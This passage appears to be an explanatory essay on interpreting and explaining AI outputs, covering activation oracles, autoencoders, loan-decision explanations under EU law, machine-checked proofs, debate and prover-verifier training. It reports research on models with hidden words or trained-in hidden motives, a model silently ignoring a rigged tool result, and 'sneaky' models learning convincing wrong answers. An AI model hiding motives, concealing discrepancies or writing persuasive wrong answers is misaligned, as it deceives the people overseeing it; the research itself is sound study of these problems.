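An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training, which includes questions and answers about prompts, yes-or-no questions, and guessing the words before or after an activation. The oracle receives the activation under study, h, through one of its own activations, r, which becomes r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖. This adds the direction of h, rescaled to the size of r.

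An investigator can ask an oracle a specific question, which an autoencoder doesn't allow. But the question may also suggest an answer, much as Ericsson and Simon thought that asking people for reasons can lead them to infer some. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points. An oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it reveals nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the text.

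Researchers can avoid this last problem by using models that have learned a secret word but never write it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests four oracles on 20 such words. In the table, AUC shows how well a measure of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Oracle | Right when writing freely | Right when choosing from the 20 words | AUC of the confidence it stated | AUC of agreement among 20 answers |
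|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

All four did much better than the 5% expected from guessing, so they were getting some information from the activations. But their free-form answers were usually wrong, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to which ones were right. Gemma 2 9B's stated confidence was 100% almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's was higher on average when its answer was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up was a much better guide. Giving the oracle a list of possible answers helped most, but an investigator looking for an unknown motive has no such list.

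Bauer and colleagues also used agreement to filter answers in a secret-word task. Without a filter, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the answers were left. For every 100 questions, the filter leaves about 18 right answers and one wrong one, compared with about 47 right and 53 wrong without it.

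Agreement won't help if an oracle has learned not to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained some oracles on ordinary models and others on models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, oracles trained on an ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding that same word. The word was still detectable inside the oracles that failed to name it. Perhaps an oracle learns to treat a concept as background when it is present throughout its training. Training an oracle on a suspicious model could therefore make the oracle worse at finding what that model is hiding.

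### Which steps can be recovered, and at what cost

Researchers can now recover some steps that represent something we can name, such as Texas, a last digit or a planned rhyme. The best evidence comes from changing a step and finding that the answer changes as predicted. Getting this evidence takes a lot of work, because researchers have to train the substitute network and then study each prompt, and most prompts don't yield a satisfying account.

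Autoencoders save some of this work by helping researchers decide where to look. In one test, Anthropic had an AI investigator look for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

Autoencoders also take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. The verbalizer then writes about 500 word pieces for each activation, so reading every position in a conversation of 10,000 word pieces would produce about five million. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer conversations, so they have to choose which parts to read and may miss the part that matters.

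The operations that connect the steps are harder to recover. An autoencoder describes what a single activation represents, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it can't show what algorithm the model is using. Attribution graphs show some of the connections, but only as the substitute network represents them. Removing a hint and running the model again is usually a better way to find out whether the hint caused an answer, and it is how Denamganaï and Bazzani and Mossing knew the right answers in their own tests. This shows the hint's influence, but not the steps through which it worked.

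The tools work best in combination. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The researchers found where the model's answer came from, but not how it had calculated 491.

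## What an explanation of an AI output has to provide

Finding out that Claude relied on its own answer of 491 explains why it ignored the tool's answer of 492, but not how Claude adds. Whether that is enough depends on whether someone wants to know what caused the output, why they should think it is right, or what would have changed it. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others.

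### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's program gives loan applicants two points for every €100 of monthly income, subtracts ten points for every missed payment in the past two years, and refuses anyone who scores below 50. One applicant earns €3,000 a month and has always paid on time. But a credit agency has confused her with someone of the same name, so her file shows two missed payments.

| | Points for income | Points for missed payments | Score | Result |
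|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her file as it stands | 60 | −20 | 40 | Refused |
| With €500 more income | 70 | −20 | 50 | Approved |
| With the correct payment record | 60 | 0 | 60 | Approved |

The program refused her because it took away 20 points for two missed payments. When she hears this, she knows there is a mistake in her file. But she can't tell from this explanation whether the program is good at predicting who repays, because the bank could describe the calculation just as accurately if income and missed payments had nothing to do with repayment.

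The bank is more interested in whether the refusal is right. Suppose it used to lend to people with lower scores, and 20% of those who scored about 40 didn't repay, when it can afford only 8%. That is a good reason to refuse people who score 40, but it wouldn't help anyone find the mistake in her file, because it relies on the file being correct. The evidence will also become outdated, because once the bank refuses everyone below 50, it no longer finds out which of them would have repaid. It therefore loses the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think skilled judgment depends on.

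A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €500 more. This helps her if she is about to get a raise, but it misleads her if she wants to contest the refusal, because it makes her income look like the problem. She would also have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, and hearing that would have led her to the mistake. There are usually many such changes, and whoever writes the explanation decides which ones to mention.

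With a formula this simple, anyone who knows the calculation can work out what would change the result. With a neural network, a complete list of activations would accurately record the cause but wouldn't help the applicant. The bank can still test what would change the result without understanding the network, for example by running it again with a higher income. Researchers do the same when they remove a hint to see whether it changed a model's answer.

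This method can miss causes, though, as can deleting one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning when the reasoning reaches its answer in two independent ways. If a program refused anyone who earns less than €3,500 and anyone with two missed payments, an applicant with both problems would still be refused if only one were fixed.

Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that seeing an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to achieve goals such as fair procedures, trust, and decisions that people can contest and plan around. The loan example partly supports them. The applicant can plan her finances if she knows what would change the result, and the bank can trust the program because of its record, without either seeing its inner workings. But the applicant would have had trouble contesting the decision without learning that the program had counted two missed payments.

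### Whether people ask too much of machines

A human loan officer might not know the real reason for a refusal either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) agree that transparency matters, but worry that people expect an unrealistic amount of it from machines, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out their reasoning as two premises: that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and that if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

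There is good evidence that human decisions can be opaque, even to the people who make them. People who didn't notice that an experimenter had switched two photographs gave reasons for a choice they had never made. But people who chose between homes described what mattered to them fairly accurately, and better than observers could. So human decisions may be opaque in some cases and not in others. Whether they are opaque also depends on what kind of transparency we mean. A bank can test its program by submitting the same application twice with one detail changed, but this test is harder to run on a loan officer, who would remember the first version.

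The second premise is harder to defend. If human deciders are opaque, we could ask more of them instead of asking less of machines. A fault in a program can also do more damage than a fault in a person, because a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants that officer handles, while a faulty program affects everyone who applies. If several banks buy their scores from the same agency, an applicant may run into the same fault at each of them. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and describe two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

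The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes researchers who argue that holding algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people may be "detrimental to social welfare". London makes a similar argument about medical AI. The magazine replies that it matters whether the algorithm is in fact more accurate, and asks for clear evidence in fields such as hiring and healthcare. In lending, that evidence is hard to get, because nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid.

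The argument about accuracy also applies only to demands that would make a system less accurate. A bank can tell an applicant that its program counted two missed payments without switching to a less accurate program. Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case against demanding a complete account of a system's inner workings, since loan officers don't give a complete account of their own thinking either, but a much weaker one against asking which information the system used and what would have changed the result.

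### What European law requires

European courts have had to decide how much a company must explain. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least a sufficient reason why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do in practice.

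The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may also be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor easy to understand. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

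The company has to give the cause of its decision to meet the "actually applied" requirement, and a counterfactual to meet the one about different data. A language model's plausible but invented reason for a refusal would presumably not meet the first requirement. The ruling doesn't require the company to prove that its assessment was right, but the explanation must enable the customer to challenge it, which may be difficult. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes work by three researchers in Germany who showed that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong.

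The GDPR does apply a double standard, because this right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. However, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which SmarterArticles says applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a newer right whenever automated processing is involved in assessing whether they can repay. They can ask for an explanation, put their side to a human being and request a review. The applicant with the wrong payment record would probably benefit most from the review, since someone could correct her file.

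Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask any organization that uses a high-risk AI system to make certain decisions about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that judge people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

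It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, but according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the requirements for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A borrower could argue that the right already exists, and a bank could answer that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Until a court settles this, borrowers can more safely rely on the GDPR and the credit directive.

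### Proofs that a machine has checked

People can decide whether to rely on a mathematical result by checking its proof, without knowing how the result was produced. A program called Lean can now check proofs one logical step at a time. A recent result about *polytopes* (flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions) shows how far this can go.

The diameter of a polytope is the largest number of edges you might need to walk along to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that a polytope with n faces in d dimensions never has a diameter greater than n − d. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and you can always get from one corner to another in at most 6 − 3 = 3 steps. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5% over Hirsch's limit. That left the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that the diameter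 never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n³ + d³.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by one of its AI models. Kalai, who wrote about the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), had led an online collaboration that tried to settle the question in 2010. The new polytopes in d dimensions have 2d faces, and their diameters eventually exceed any polynomial in d as d grows. A cube in d dimensions has the same number of faces but a diameter of only d.

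Huiberts says in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she hasn't looked at the proof but believes the result because Lean has checked it. She couldn't have confirmed it by counting edges, because the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model she consulted. Anyone can test the answer to Ramanujan's puzzle about the houses without an argument for it, but the proof is the only practical evidence for this result.

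Lean's check would give the same result however the model had found the proof. The model may have adapted an older construction, or tried thousands that failed. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the result. Mathematicians can know that the conjecture is false without knowing any of this, just as they can rely on Berndt's proofs without knowing how Ramanujan found his results.

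*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. If someone had defined "diameter" wrongly, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a different theorem. Many AI results aren't formally checked at all. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results it hasn't formalized "could have issues".

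A proof can be correct and still disappoint mathematicians. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists describe solving problems as only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be useful landmarks because solving them almost always took new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers too quickly for this to happen.

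In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can't use a result until we understand it, but "A Severe Misalignment" makes a point about the purpose of research. Levent Doğan, in the other reply, agrees with it about the purpose but complains that universities and journals have long rewarded people for output.

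Understanding may still come later. Kalai mentions that a colleague is planning an online seminar to study the new results on linear programming, and in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI hopes that mathematicians will develop the ideas behind some earlier results. But the medallists want to understand the mathematics, not the model. They might learn nothing about polytopes from a complete record of the model's activations. A clearer proof by someone else could show them why the conjecture fails, but not how the model found its own proof.

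### Splitting a judgment into parts

Nobody can prove in Lean that a bank was right to refuse a loan. *Factored cognition* is the idea of splitting such a judgment into small questions that people can answer separately, without having to judge the whole case. For the loan, one person could check the applicant's file, another could check the program's arithmetic, and a third could look up how often people with her score repay.

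However, small mistakes add up. If a judgment has 20 parts and people get each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, they will get all 20 right only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). In a proposal called *debate*, a person has to check much less. One AI system defends an answer and splits it into parts. A second system disputes one part, the first splits that part further, and they repeat this until they reach a statement simple enough for a person to judge. If every claim has ten parts and they split three times, the full breakdown would contain 1,000 of these final statements, but the person judges only one. The method depends on the second system finding the flaw if there is one.

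In a podcast that Harth quotes, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mentions Ramanujan as a hard case for factored cognition. Shah says that asking yourself which continued fraction is the answer, and then just getting it, "does not sound very decomposable". Harth, who thinks most steps in all thinking are hidden, takes the problem seriously. However finely you split a question, someone still has to judge the smallest parts, and nobody can split up what happens in that person's head. Experts can judge larger parts than beginners can, but they usually learn this over years, and people who each spend a short time on a small part won't get that experience. A scheme could employ experts from the start, but Harth doesn't think it could add much to the abilities they came with.

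The objection is stronger for finding answers than for checking them. Anyone with a pencil can check Ramanujan's house number, so the insight that produced it doesn't need to be broken into steps as long as the check can be. But some judgments are no easier to check than to make. If a grandmaster feels that White is winning, you could consider each of Black's replies separately, but most of them lead to positions that also take a grandmaster to judge.

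### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to play two roles, helpful and sneaky. The larger model earned rewards in both roles for solutions that the verifier accepted, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

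As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful solutions also became more accurate, but training a model only to get the right answer improved its accuracy more, while making its solutions harder to follow. The researchers call this gap in accuracy a legibility tax, and it may be quite different in size for today's much stronger models. The sneaky solutions are a more lasting worry, because they show that a model can also learn to write wrong answers that people find convincing. The method also relied on problems with known answers, which a bank doesn't have for the people it refuses.

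Even when it works, this training rewards a solution for being correct and easy to check, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, then cites her low income and a missed payment. Both facts may be true and may together justify refusing her. Someone could check the explanation and find no mistake, but she still wouldn't know how the bank had reached its decision. To find out, someone would have to change the postcode and run the model again.
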